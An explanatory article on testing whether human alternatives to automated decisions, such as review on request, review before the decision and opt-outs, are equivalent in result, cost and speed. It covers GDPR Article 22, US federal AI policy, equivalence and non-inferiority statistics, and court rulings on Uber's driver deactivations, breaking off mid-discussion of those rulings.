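# Testing whether the human alternative to an automated decision is genuinely equivalent

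## Three kinds of human alternative and what equivalence means

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or in effect settles, without real human judgment. Organisations make such decisions about credit, insurance claims, welfare benefits and university places, among other things. Laws and company policies often offer people a human alternative, which is any way to get a human judgment instead of the automated decision or in addition to it. These alternatives differ in when the human gets involved and how much that human already knows about the machine's answer.

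In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse named Marta applies on a bank's website for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The next morning she receives a refusal. The bank's scoring software has counted her seven months of parental leave as unemployment, though she does not know that. She writes back and asks for a human to look at her application.

An employee may already have looked at Marta's application. In *review before the decision*, the software produces a score or a recommendation, and an employee examines it before the bank sends its answer. The applicant does not request this review and may never learn that an employee was involved. An employee who had Marta's payslips and ten minutes to read them might well have caught the mistake, but one with two hundred files to clear by noon probably would not have.

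*Review on request* begins after the refusal is issued. An employee reopens the file and upholds or reverses the refusal. Marta has to find out that she can ask for a review, make her case and wait, but she can also supply information the software lacked, such as a letter from her employer about the leave. Like an employee who reviews before the decision, the reviewer knows the machine's answer before forming a view. Both therefore risk automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgment or other evidence should have led to a different conclusion.

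With an *opt-out*, Marta would have asked for a human to decide instead of the machine before any decision was made. A loan officer would then have worked through her application from the start without seeing the score. If the officer can see the score at all, the bank is offering review before the decision rather than an opt-out.

### What Article 22 gives Marta

Marta lives in the European Union, so her request falls under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. People do not have to invoke this right for it to apply. Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the EU's Court of Justice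 settled in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores that the paragraph works as a prohibition in principle.

Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, reports the prevailing view that a bank's refusal to make a contract has no legal effect, because it leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged. The refusal can still have a similarly significant effect, and the commentary's examples of such effects include the automatic rejection of an online credit application, so Marta is probably covered.

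Paragraph 2 makes exceptions, allowing an organisation to decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Thomas Helbing reads "necessary" as indispensable, not merely useful.

The safeguards are in paragraph 3. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let Marta obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, paragraph 3 does not apply, and her protection is whatever safeguards that law contains. (Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records. The United Kingdom, which kept the article when it left the EU, has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.)

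Of the three arrangements, Article 22 provides only review on request, in paragraph 3, which is less than people tend to assume. Review before the decision takes the case outside the article, provided the employee has the power to change the machine's result and really uses it. Thomas Helbing adds that the right to human intervention then does not apply, so Marta cannot claim a second look. The article contains no opt-out, and Helbing reads paragraph 3 as giving no general right to be spared automated decisions. He thinks a bank that breaches paragraph 1 can comply by placing a competent reviewer in the process, without keeping a human lending desk open alongside the software.

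The article also does not guarantee that the human route will match the automated one. The reviewer may confirm the refusal after a proper examination, and the article guarantees nothing about speed or cost. Article 12 of the same regulation requires an organisation to respond to such requests free of charge and normally within a month, but that is much slower than the automated refusal, which came overnight, and no rule entitles Marta to compensation for her time. The bank does not owe her a full statement of reasons either. Helbing thinks the GDPR requires an explanation only so far as she needs one to see how the bank took her point of view into account.

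### The American blueprint and what became of it

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an early official US statement of the broader idea that a person should be able to choose a human and lose nothing by it. The white paper has five principles for automated systems, and the White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* sets out the fifth in full. Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system, where appropriate, without being "disadvantaged for that choice". They should also have timely access to human review when the system fails or when they want to contest what it did to them.

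Much of the principle could serve as a draft measurement plan. The human route should not be unreasonably burdensome "as compared to the automated system's equivalent", and its outcomes should be equitable compared with the machine's. If a reviewer overrules the machine, the organisation has to apply the new decision across all its systems and undo the consequences of the old one. For Marta, that would include removing any trace the refusal had left on her record. Organisations should publish mean and maximum waiting times, an assessment of the extra burden, and aggregate figures on who chooses the human. The principle is qualified by "where appropriate", which the white paper ties to reasonable expectations in a given context, and this leaves a reluctant organisation a lot of discretion.

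The white paper was not binding, but *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how parts of it became so. (Friedler helped write the Blueprint, so she knows its history firsthand and has a stake in it.) An executive order of October 2023 told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to draw on the Blueprint. OMB's memorandum of 28 March 2024 then required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to provide timely human consideration where practicable. It also required an opt-out for people who would prefer human review, as Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* describes. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it had a waiver.

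Just over a year later the new administration replaced the memorandum with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which has neither the duty to notify nor the general opt-out. Friedler and Selbst concede that many of the cuts are hard to interpret, since the text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, but they regard the removal of these two duties as targeted and as a move away from individual rights. Agencies must still give people "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate", and the process should not burden them unnecessarily. An opt-out remains only for pilot programmes, when possible. Federal policy has thus gone from offering both routes to offering mainly review on request, and it never applied to private lenders.

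The American rule is wider than the European one in how it treats human involvement. Article 22 stops applying once a human has really taken part in the decision. OMB's requirements apply whenever the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, even if a human oversees the decision. An employee's involvement in the process therefore does not excuse an agency from offering a review.

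### What to compare

Between them, the European and American texts supply most of what a comparison of the two routes has to cover.

| What to compare | What it covers | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Result | What the person ends up with | Does she get the loan, and on what terms? |
| Accuracy | Whether the result fits the facts and the rules | Did the bank count her leave correctly? |
| Cost to the person | Fees, hours, travel, paperwork, lost pay | Must she give up a shift to visit a branch? |
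| Time | From the application to an answer that takes effect | Has someone else bought the car by then? |
| Ease of access | Finding, understanding and using the route | Could she find out whom to ask, and how? |
| Treatment on the way | Whether someone hears her and responds | Did anyone deal with her point about the leave? |

Better results for applicants and greater accuracy diverge more often than one might expect. A loan officer who approves everyone gives applicants better results than the software does but is less accurate, and some of those applicants will end up with debts they cannot repay. Accuracy is also harder to observe, because nobody finds out whether a person who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

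If people cannot reach a human alternative, how well it does on the other rows makes no difference to them. One of the White House's examples is an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human option was readily available, and many people could not get their benefits. Treatment on the way is the least tangible item, but it has a legal basis in the right to express a point of view. Thomas Helbing takes that right to mean that a human must actually consider what the person submits, and that a choice among ready-made statements is not enough.

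The baseline for comparison depends on the kind of human alternative. For an opt-out, it is fairly clearly what would have happened to the same person on the automated route. Review on request has no single obvious baseline, because the person has already been through the automated route and received a bad outcome. If the bank reverses Marta's refusal after five weeks, she is better off than if she had never asked, but worse off than an applicant whose leave the software read correctly on the first day. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a bank that reports only the first leaves out the five-week delay. Review before the decision offers no second route, since every file goes through the same reviewers, so the useful comparison is with what the software would have decided alone.

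### A real judgment and equal treatment

Matching results do not show that the human alternative is equivalent to the automated route. Rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's output without examining it, reproduces the machine's results exactly, so it would score perfectly on a test that only compared results.

In a hypothetical example, software reviews 1,000 loan applications and approves 700. Three employees then review the same applications, and each also approves 700. Anna confirms every decision without opening a file. Boris reads every file and reverses 120 decisions, approving 60 people the software had refused and refusing 60 it had approved. Carla reverses 60 refusals and 60 approvals at random.

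The approval rate does not distinguish these employees. The override rate, the share of machine outputs that human reviewers change, separates Anna, whose rate is zero, from Boris and Carla, whose rates are both 12 percent. But only one of those two exercised any judgment, and telling which requires knowing whether the changes were right, that is, whether the people they let in were people like Marta, whose files the software had misread. Anna's zero does not by itself prove that she failed to exercise judgment, because a conscientious reviewer would also have changed nothing if the software had been correct on all 1,000 files. Thomas Helbing likewise argues that in law a high rate of adoption is evidence, but not conclusive proof, that the software effectively decides.

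Evidence of real judgment therefore has to come less from matching results than from what the reviewer had in front of her, how long she spent on it, whether she had the competence and authority to decide otherwise, and whether she catches mistakes that the tester knows are there. Authority is easy to overlook. The White House text describes a patient who could not get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation herself, but the doctors were still afraid to override the system, and she went without the medication.

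Even if Marta's request reaches Boris and he exercises real judgment, he may leave her worse off than the software leaves other people. He may need six weeks and three original documents, see applicants only on weekday mornings, or be stricter than the software. He may also be wrong, since a human alternative "will not always have the right answer", according to the White House text. He can do all of this without being a rubber stamp, so an inquiry into whether he reads the files would not reveal it.

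Equivalence needs two separate tests, one of whether the human judgment is real and one of whether the person who asks for it is left no worse off. "No worse off" is a better standard than "the same" because people like Marta ask for a human in the hope of a different answer. But someone still has to set a numerical limit in advance on how much longer, more expensive or less favourable the human route may be and still count as equal. Statisticians call this limit the equivalence margin.

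Which of the two questions matters more depends on the arrangement. In review before the decision, the main question is whether the judgment is real, because the applicant neither chooses the route nor does anything extra to use it. In a true opt-out, the officer never sees the score and so cannot rubber-stamp it. The main question there is whether opting out means a longer wait, more expense or a lower chance of approval for the applicant. Both questions apply in full to review on request, because the reviewer starts from an answer the bank has already given, and Marta has already lost time by the time anyone opens her file.

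## How to test equivalence in outcomes, cost and speed

Suppose Marta's bank sets up a true opt-out and wants to show that people who use it do no worse than people who let the software decide. In a hypothetical pilot, it randomly assigns 400 applications to each route. The software approves 60 percent and the loan officers approve 57 percent. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.39, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but this doesn't show that the two routes give the same results.

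The data do not support that announcement. An ordinary test assumes there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would be under that assumption. With 400 files per route, a gap of 3 points would be unsurprising if the routes were identical, but equally unsurprising if the officers were really 6 points stricter. A small enough pilot will show "no significant difference" between almost any two routes, so a bank that wants this finding has a reason to keep its pilot small.

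Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this claim on a non-significant result. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) object to the same reasoning in audits that declare a medical AI model fair because its performance did not differ significantly between two groups of patients.

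### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the analyst starts from the opposite assumption, that the routes differ by at least the equivalence margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which Lakens sets out step by step. It comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

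Say the bank sets a margin of 5 percentage points before the pilot. The gap is the software's approval rate minus the officers' rate. The first test checks whether the data rule out a gap of +5 points or more, which would mean the officers are much stricter. The second checks whether the data rule out a gap of −5 points or less, which would mean the officers are much more lenient. The bank may call the routes equivalent only if both tests succeed.

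If each test allows a 5 percent chance of error, a 90 percent confidence interval gives the same answer. The analyst draws the interval around the observed gap and checks whether all of it lies between −5 and +5 points. In the pilot, the standard error of the gap is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 400 + 0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 5.7 points on either side of the observed 3, so the interval runs from about −2.7 to 8.7. It excludes the possibility that officers are 5 points more lenient than the software, but not that they are 8 points stricter. The pilot has shown neither a difference nor equivalence, a result Lakens calls undetermined.

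The bank then repeats the exercise with 4,000 applications per route and gets the same two approval rates. The interval now runs from about 1.2 to 4.8. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. It also lies inside the margin, so the routes are equivalent by the bank's definition. Both findings can be true because the officers are a little stricter, but by less than the bank had said would matter.

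The bank passes only narrowly, though. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026, calls for drug companies to use a 95 percent interval, which cuts the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. In the bank's larger trial, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.2, so the bank fails. The confidence level therefore has to be set in advance along with the margin, or the bank can pick whichever level lets it pass.

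The *non-inferiority test* is the one-sided version of this procedure. It only has to rule out that the human route is worse by the margin or more. If the officers approved 68 percent of applicants and the software 60 percent, the human route would fail an equivalence test but pass a non-inferiority test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses non-inferiority for a similar reason when testing whether AI models can stand in for human raters, since an equivalence test would reject a model that did better than the humans.

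A non-inferiority test matches the "no worse off" standard, so it suits most of the bank's comparisons. Lenders may still want the two-sided version for approval rates, to rule out officers who are far too lenient. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used the two-sided version, with a preregistered margin, on a related question about attitudes towards appeals and opt-outs.

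### How many decisions a test needs

Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which for two approval rates becomes:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ margin²

Here n is the number of files on each route and p is the approval rate. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, and is 1.645 for a risk of 5 percent. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance that the test will show equivalence when the routes really are equal, and is 1.282 for a power of 80 percent. With an approval rate of 60 percent, no true difference and a margin of 0.05, the test needs about 1,645 files per route. A non-inferiority test with the same error risk and power needs about 1,190 per route.

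Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the required sample to nearly 6,600 files per route. If the margin stays at 5 points but the officers are really 2 points stricter, only 3 points of it remain, and the bank needs about 3,300 files per route for the same 80 percent chance of passing.

Few people opt out, which makes equivalence harder to test. Even with unlimited automated decisions for comparison, the bank would need about 820 human ones. Showing equivalence for small groups of applicants is harder still. Watson and colleagues calculate how many patients an auditor needs to show that a model detects a disease about equally well in two groups. With their default settings, the auditor needs roughly 900 patients if the groups are the same size, but 2,600 if the smaller group makes up a tenth of the total. People returning from parental leave are a small share of any bank's applicants,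 so the bank could show that its routes are equivalent overall and still know very little about how the officers treat people like Marta.

### Equal approval rates and different people

Suppose next that software and officers each decide the same 1,000 files, without either knowing the other's answer.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software approves** | 480 | 120 | 600 |
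| **Software refuses** | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Each route approves exactly 60 percent, and with this many paired decisions the 90 percent interval for the difference in approval rates runs from about −2.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so the bank comfortably passes its equivalence test. Yet the outcome for 240 people depends entirely on the route. Only the officer would approve 120 of them, and only the automated system would approve the other 120. The two groups cancel out in the approval rates, but that doesn't help someone whom the system refuses and the officer would have approved.

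The two routes agree on 760 files, or 76 percent, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. If each route approved a random 60 percent of the files, both would approve 36 percent and both would refuse 16 percent, so they would agree on 52 percent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here, agreement is 24 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 48, so kappa is 0.5.

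Two groups of humans can produce the same pattern. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two separate committees handled each of 882 submitted papers. The committees accepted very similar numbers of papers, 206 and 195, but they disagreed on 203, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kappa works out at about 0.34, lower than in the invented loan files, although no software took part in the decisions.

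A kappa of 0.5 between software and officers is hard to interpret until the bank knows how well two officers agree with each other. If two officers who decide independently also reach 0.5, moving an applicant from the software to an officer introduces about as much variation as moving them from one officer to another. If two officers reach 0.8, the software must be assessing files noticeably differently from the officers.

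Omar and colleagues make this comparison a formal test. They replace one rating of each item in a panel of human ratings with an AI model's, and test whether agreement within the panel drops by more than a margin. The margin depends on how much the humans disagree with one another, and by default it allows that disagreement to grow by a tenth. With a standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* uses a simpler method. It takes the agreement rate between readers who all use the standard set of images and subtracts the rate when one of them uses a reduced set. Both methods are useful when nobody has a correct answer to check against.

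Human decisions can be an unreliable standard for testing equivalence. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019) had four psychiatrists independently judge how much work each of a group of Swiss benefit claimants could still do, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. One psychiatrist interviewed the claimant and the other three watched the video. In the first study, with 30 claimants, two psychiatrists differed by more than 25 points in 38 percent of comparisons. In a second study, after more intensive training, they did so in 26 percent. Software that agreed with psychiatrists as well as they agree with one another would be interchangeable with them, but claimants' results would still depend heavily on who assessed them.

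Kappa also misleads when one of the two answers is rare. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 401,682 English breast screenings in which two readers independently decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. At first screenings the readers agreed 93.6 percent of the time, largely because most women plainly need no recall. Of the 10,721 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both readers wanted to recall fewer than half. At later screenings, where readers had earlier images to compare, agreement rose to 97.2 percent, but kappa stayed at 0.62 because recalls were rarer, which lowers kappa.

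Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for such settings and prefer measures that depend less on how common each answer is. One of these sets chance agreement at one half, whatever the recall rate. Kappa causes little trouble when about 60 percent of loans are approved, but it has the same problem as in breast screening when a system flags one insurance claim in a hundred as fraud. Publishing the full table of four counts is safest, because anyone can then calculate the measure they prefer.

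### When the true answer is known

When the right answer can be established, the test should measure accuracy rather than agreement, because two decision-makers can agree and both be wrong. Quinn and colleagues could check two readers' screening decisions against later diagnoses. Among women at their first screening, 1,279 were diagnosed with cancer by the time of their next scheduled screen. The two readers had agreed on about 90 percent of these women, but in 461 cases they had agreed not to recall them. Some of those tumours were probably not yet visible, so not all of these decisions were mistakes, but a high rate of agreement is a poor guide to how many cancers both readers missed.

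With known answers, the bank can compare the errors of each route directly, and it needs the truth for fewer files than one might think. In the 760 files on which the software and the officers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those files cannot show which route is more accurate. In each of the 240 disputed files exactly one of them is right. If the officers turn out to be right in 150 and the software in 90, the officers are more accurate by 60 files in 1,000, or 6 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares automated decision methods on shared items with McNemar's test, which likewise depends only on the disputed items. (Seeded errors, known mistakes that a tester places among real cases, are another way to obtain a true answer.)

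### Deciding the same file twice

The loan table came from a *blind double decision*. The bank draws a random sample of incoming applications, and the software decides each one. An officer then decides the same applications without seeing the score or the software's decision, and ideally without knowing which applications are in the test. Before starting, the bank has to settle which decision will count when the two differ.

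The NeurIPS organisers took most of these precautions. They picked a tenth of the papers at random, did not tell the committees about the duplicates, and made sure that nobody handled both copies of a paper. They accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw, and so accepted 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. A bank that adopted this rule would make 120 loans that its software had refused. Because every disputed applicant would receive a loan, the bank could eventually tell from their repayments whether the software or the human reviewer had been right, which lenders can rarely do.

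Because the same people appear on both sides, there is no selection effect, the distortion that arises when different kinds of people choose different routes. The design also needs fewer files. At the level of agreement shown in the table, about 820 files decided twice give as much information as 1,645 separate files on each route.

Half of the work may take almost no effort, because software can score a file in the background while a human decides it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such data from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 943 cases the judge decided without seeing an algorithm's recommendation, which the researchers had on file. Judge and algorithm agreed in 70 percent of cases, with a kappa of about 0.30. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 195 cases where the judge released the person without it, and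 the reverse happened in 89. The algorithm therefore recommended cash bail 11 percentage points more often than the judge imposed it, well beyond a 5-point margin.

A blind double decision reveals little about what the human route is like to use. The applicant goes through only one process, so the bank learns nothing about waiting, travel or how staff treat people. An officer who works from the same file as the software also has no chance to hear about Marta's parental leave. The design does not fit review on request either, because there the reviewer has already seen the refusal. To study that kind of review, the bank needs another officer who decides the same files after seeing the software's answers. The bank can then measure the influence of those answers by how much closer this officer's decisions are to them than the blind officer's are.

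### Assigning people at random

In a randomised trial, the bank assigns each applicant to a route at random and records the result, costs and time for everybody. Apart from the route, the two groups then differ only by chance, even in things the bank never measured. This is the most direct way to compare the routes on all three measures, as long as the bank counts people in their assigned group even if they later gave up or switched. The European Medicines Agency likewise expects drug trials to include all randomised patients in the analysis, with few exceptions.

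Careless execution is more dangerous in an equivalence trial than in an ordinary trial, where it tends to hide the difference the researcher hopes to find. The agency warns that deficiencies in a trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which in an equivalence trial favors the result the researcher wants. Suppose the officers are 6 points stricter than the software, but a third of the files meant for them go to the software by mistake. The measured gap shrinks to 4 points, and a human route that should have failed may pass.

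Random assignment also assumes that one person's route does not affect another person's result. This assumption fails if the trial sends 4,000 files to a desk staffed for 200, because the bank would then be measuring how an overloaded desk performs. Random assignment is ethically difficult too, because some people who want a human will be assigned to the software, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that anyone may opt out.

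The bank also never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation solves part of this problem. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 applicants on each route, the software approves 600, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. The officers approve 570, of whom 530 repay and 40 default. The software's errors are its 60 bad loans plus the good borrowers it refused. The number of good borrowers it refused is unknown, but it equals all the good borrowers in the group minus the 540 it approved. In the same way, the officers' errors are 40 plus all the good borrowers in their group minus 530. Because applicants were assigned at random, the total number of good borrowers should be the same in both groups, apart from luck, so it cancels when the bank subtracts one route's errors from the other's. The officers therefore make 10 fewer errors per 1,000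 applicants, even though the bank does not know either route's total.

This calculation treats a bad loan and a wrongful refusal as equally serious, though a bank could weight them differently. It also requires that the route affect repayment only through the decision itself, so the cancellation no longer holds if the officers give applicants budgeting advice while they decide. In the Wisconsin trial, judges were randomly assigned to see or not see the algorithm's recommendation in each case, and the algorithm never decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate the difference between judges with and without the recommendation, but could give only a range for the algorithm on its own.

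### Encouraging people to use the human route

If applicants can already opt out of the automated decision, the bank cannot simply compare those who do with those who do not. Suppose 5 percent of applicants choose an officer, and officers approve 45 percent of them, while the software approves 61 percent of everyone else. The officers may be harsher than the software, or people may opt out because their finances are complicated and they expect the software to refuse them, and they would have done badly on either route.

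An *encouragement design* avoids this problem while leaving everyone free to choose a route. The bank picks half of its applicants at random and sends them a letter that explains the opt-out and gives a number to call. In this example, 25 percent of the people with a letter use the human route, compared with 5 percent of those without one. The bank then compares everyone who received the letter with everyone who did not, whichever route they took, and finds that it approved 61 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second.

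For every 100 people, the letter moved 20 to the human route and led to one more approval. If the letter had no other effect, that approval must have come from those 20 people. The human route therefore raised approvals by 5 percentage points (1 in 20) among the people the letter persuaded. The general formula is the difference in approvals divided by the difference in take-up, here 1 point ÷ 0.20 = 5 points.

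The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who receives the letter.
- The letter affects approvals only by moving people to the human route. A letter that also reminded people to attach their payslips would break this assumption, because complete files do better with the software too.
- The letter does not put anyone off the human route who would otherwise have used it.
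- The additional demand does not change how officers treat other applicants, for instance by lengthening the queue.

Even if all four hold, the 5 points apply only to the 20 percent whom the letter persuaded to opt out. They do not describe the 75 percent who stayed with the software despite the letter, or the 5 percent who would have opted out anyway and may have the strongest reasons for wanting a human. But for a bank deciding whether to publicise its opt-out, the people a letter would persuade are the right group to study.

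The greatest drawback is that this design needs many people. Because the letter changes the choice of only a fifth of its recipients, any uncertainty about the one-point difference becomes five times as large in the final estimate. With 4,000 people in each half, the 90 percent interval around the estimated 5 points would run from about −4 to 14. To test for equivalence with a 5-point margin, the bank would need about 41,000 people in each half, 25 times as many as in a trial with full random assignment. A large bank or a national benefits agency could manage that, but most organisations could not. A more persuasive letter that doubled the difference in take-up would cut the number needed to a quarter.

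### Measuring cost and speed

The cost to applicants includes fees, which are easy to record and often zero. Most of the burden is effort and lost income, so the bank has to ask a sample of applicants on each route how many hours they spent on forms, calls and travel, which documents they had to obtain and how much pay they lost. Reporting hours and money separately is better than converting the hours at each person's wage, which would make a cleaner's lost afternoon look cheaper than a lawyer's.

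Waiting can also cost people money. If Marta needs a car to reach the hospital for night shifts, a five-week delay may cost her more than any fee. Someone waiting for a benefit payment may lose income equal to the whole benefit in the meantime.

The clock should start when the person first applies and stop when an answer takes effect. A bank that starts it only when the file reaches the officer's desk leaves out the time the person spent finding out whom to ask. In its principles, the White House asked organisations to publish mean and maximum waiting times, but a few very long cases can distort the mean, and the maximum describes a single case. The bank should report the median, which gives the ordinary wait, and how long the slowest tenth of cases take. If a human desk answers half of its applicants within six days, its speed may look satisfactory even if one in ten waits longer than seven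 weeks. Those are likely to be the complicated cases, for which people most need a human.

Counting only finished cases distorts these figures because the slowest cases are still open and so are left out. To avoid this, the bank can take everyone who applied in a particular month, follow them all to a fixed date and treat any case still open then as having lasted at least until that date.

Abandoned cases can hide even more. Suppose 1,000 people opt out and 200 give up before they get an answer. The officers approve 480 of the remaining 800, which is 60 percent, the same rate as the software. But only 48 percent of the people who started on the human route got a loan. Hardly anyone gives up on the automated route, because the answer comes overnight. Some of the 200 may have found a cheaper loan elsewhere or changed their minds about the car, so the bank should ask a sample of them why they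 stopped before it counts them all as harmed.

A non-inferiority test suits cost and time because the only concern is whether the human route costs more or takes longer. Each measure needs a margin in its own units, such as two more hours of effort or ten more days for the slowest tenth of cases. It makes more sense to base the margin for time on how the delay affects people, such as whether they miss a rent payment or lose a car to another buyer. A margin based on the software's speed would fail almost every human route, because no officer will match software that answers overnight.

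If the bank claims that the human route is no worse in result, cost and time, it has to pass all three tests. Requiring all three does not increase the risk of a false claim, but it makes passing harder. Three independent tests that each have an 80 percent chance of passing will all pass only about half the time, so the bank needs a larger sample than it would for any one test alone.

In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency does not let a company widen the margin for a drug's effect by assuming that the drug will have other advantages. The company has to demonstrate those advantages separately. By the same reasoning, a bank should not accept a wider margin for approvals on the ground that people prefer dealing with a human. Surveys can show how people trade speed against accuracy, but the bank would need to collect that evidence before setting its margins.

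### Who should set the margin

The bank's larger trial passed with a margin of 5 points and would have failed with a margin of 4. Whoever chooses the margin therefore has a lot of influence over whether a trial passes, and statisticians disagree about how to choose it.

Lakens observes that psychologists often lack a theory of which differences matter, and proposes that in such cases researchers use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a reasonable convention for a laboratory with a limited budget, but it would be a bad rule for a bank, which could then justify a wide margin by running a small trial. With 400 files per route, the rule would permit a margin of about 10 points. The European Medicines Agency says that it is not good practice to set an arbitrary margin because it is achievable, and that a company in this position should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate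 the result. The agency's view is much safer when the outcome is a person's loan or benefit.

Borrowing a number from another field does not work well either. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment law, employers may be investigated if they select one group less than 80 percent as often as the most selected group. Watson and colleagues use the rule in their calculations but warn against relying on it. A model that detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another would just pass, and they think doctors would probably find that gap unacceptable. They suggest discussing margins in concrete numbers, such as how many missed cancers per 100 patients people would tolerate. Applied to the bank's 60 percent approval rate, the four-fifths rule would let the officers refuse 12 more people in every 100.

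Medicine has used such margins for longer, with mixed results. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends that a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers set the margin in advance, and that the margin be smaller where the harm is more serious. In practice, researchers, drug companies and regulators routinely choose it, according to *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs* (Morlock, Rose and Powers, 2023), although international guidance says that it should be acceptable to patients. *How do we know a treatment is good enough?* reports a survey of 41 people who design or analyse such trials, about a quarter of whom were "completely unconfident" that their margin reflected patients' views. Even where the outcome is death, *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* found only one trial protocol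 that justified its margin on clinical grounds. The others either cited earlier studies that had used the same margin or gave no reason.

The acceptable difference also depends on who is asked. Kunz and colleagues drew on a survey of more than 600 Swiss professionals about the largest acceptable difference between two psychiatrists' ratings of the same claimant. The median answer was 10 points among insurers, 15 among lawyers and judges, and 20 among psychiatrists. The psychiatrists, whose own ratings were in question, were the most tolerant. The survey covered five professional groups but not claimants.

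A bank has the same reason to judge its own human desk leniently, so it should not set the margin alone. A regulator, or a panel that includes people who have been through the process, could set the margin before the trial and state it plainly, such as "no more than five extra refusals per hundred applicants".

Reasonable people will still disagree about which margin to accept. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) proposes that researchers report the smallest margin their data support, so that each reader can compare it with the margin they would accept. For the bank, that would be about 8.7 points in the first pilot and 4.8 in the larger trial. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages choosing a margin after the trial, because it is hard to show that the data did not influence the choice. But the bank can still report the smallest supported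 margin if it bases its official verdict on the one it fixed beforehand. A consumer group that would accept no more than three additional refusals per hundred could then see that even the larger trial does not rule out a bigger gap.

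## Court rulings and fines under Article 22

A court hearing a claim under Article 22 decides whether a human really took part in the decision about one person, based on what the two sides present. It does not compare the human and automated routes across thousands of files. Its ruling can therefore depend on who has to prove what, as well as on what the reviewers did. Between 2021 and 2023, judges in Amsterdam ruled three times on whether humans had taken part when the ride-hailing company Uber dismissed drivers, and reasoned differently each time.

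### Uber's risk team in court

Drivers from Britain and Portugal went to court in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there. The company uses software to look for signs that a driver is cheating. If Uber deactivates a driver's account, the driver can no longer find passengers through the app. Uber says that the software only raises an alarm and that people make the decision.

Six drivers won the first ruling by default in February 2021 because Uber did not appear before the Amsterdam District Court, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). The judgment described the dismissals as "based solely on automated processing" and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. Because Uber offered no defence, the ruling does not show what any reviewers at the company were doing.

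In March the same court ruled on a separate claim by four drivers, and this time Uber described its procedure. When the software detects possible fraud, a specialised team investigates, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two team members must agree before Uber deactivates an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" based on this explanation and rejected the claim.

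Nobody had tested the explanation. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. The three scholars themselves considered the case clear-cut because a whole team made the decisions.

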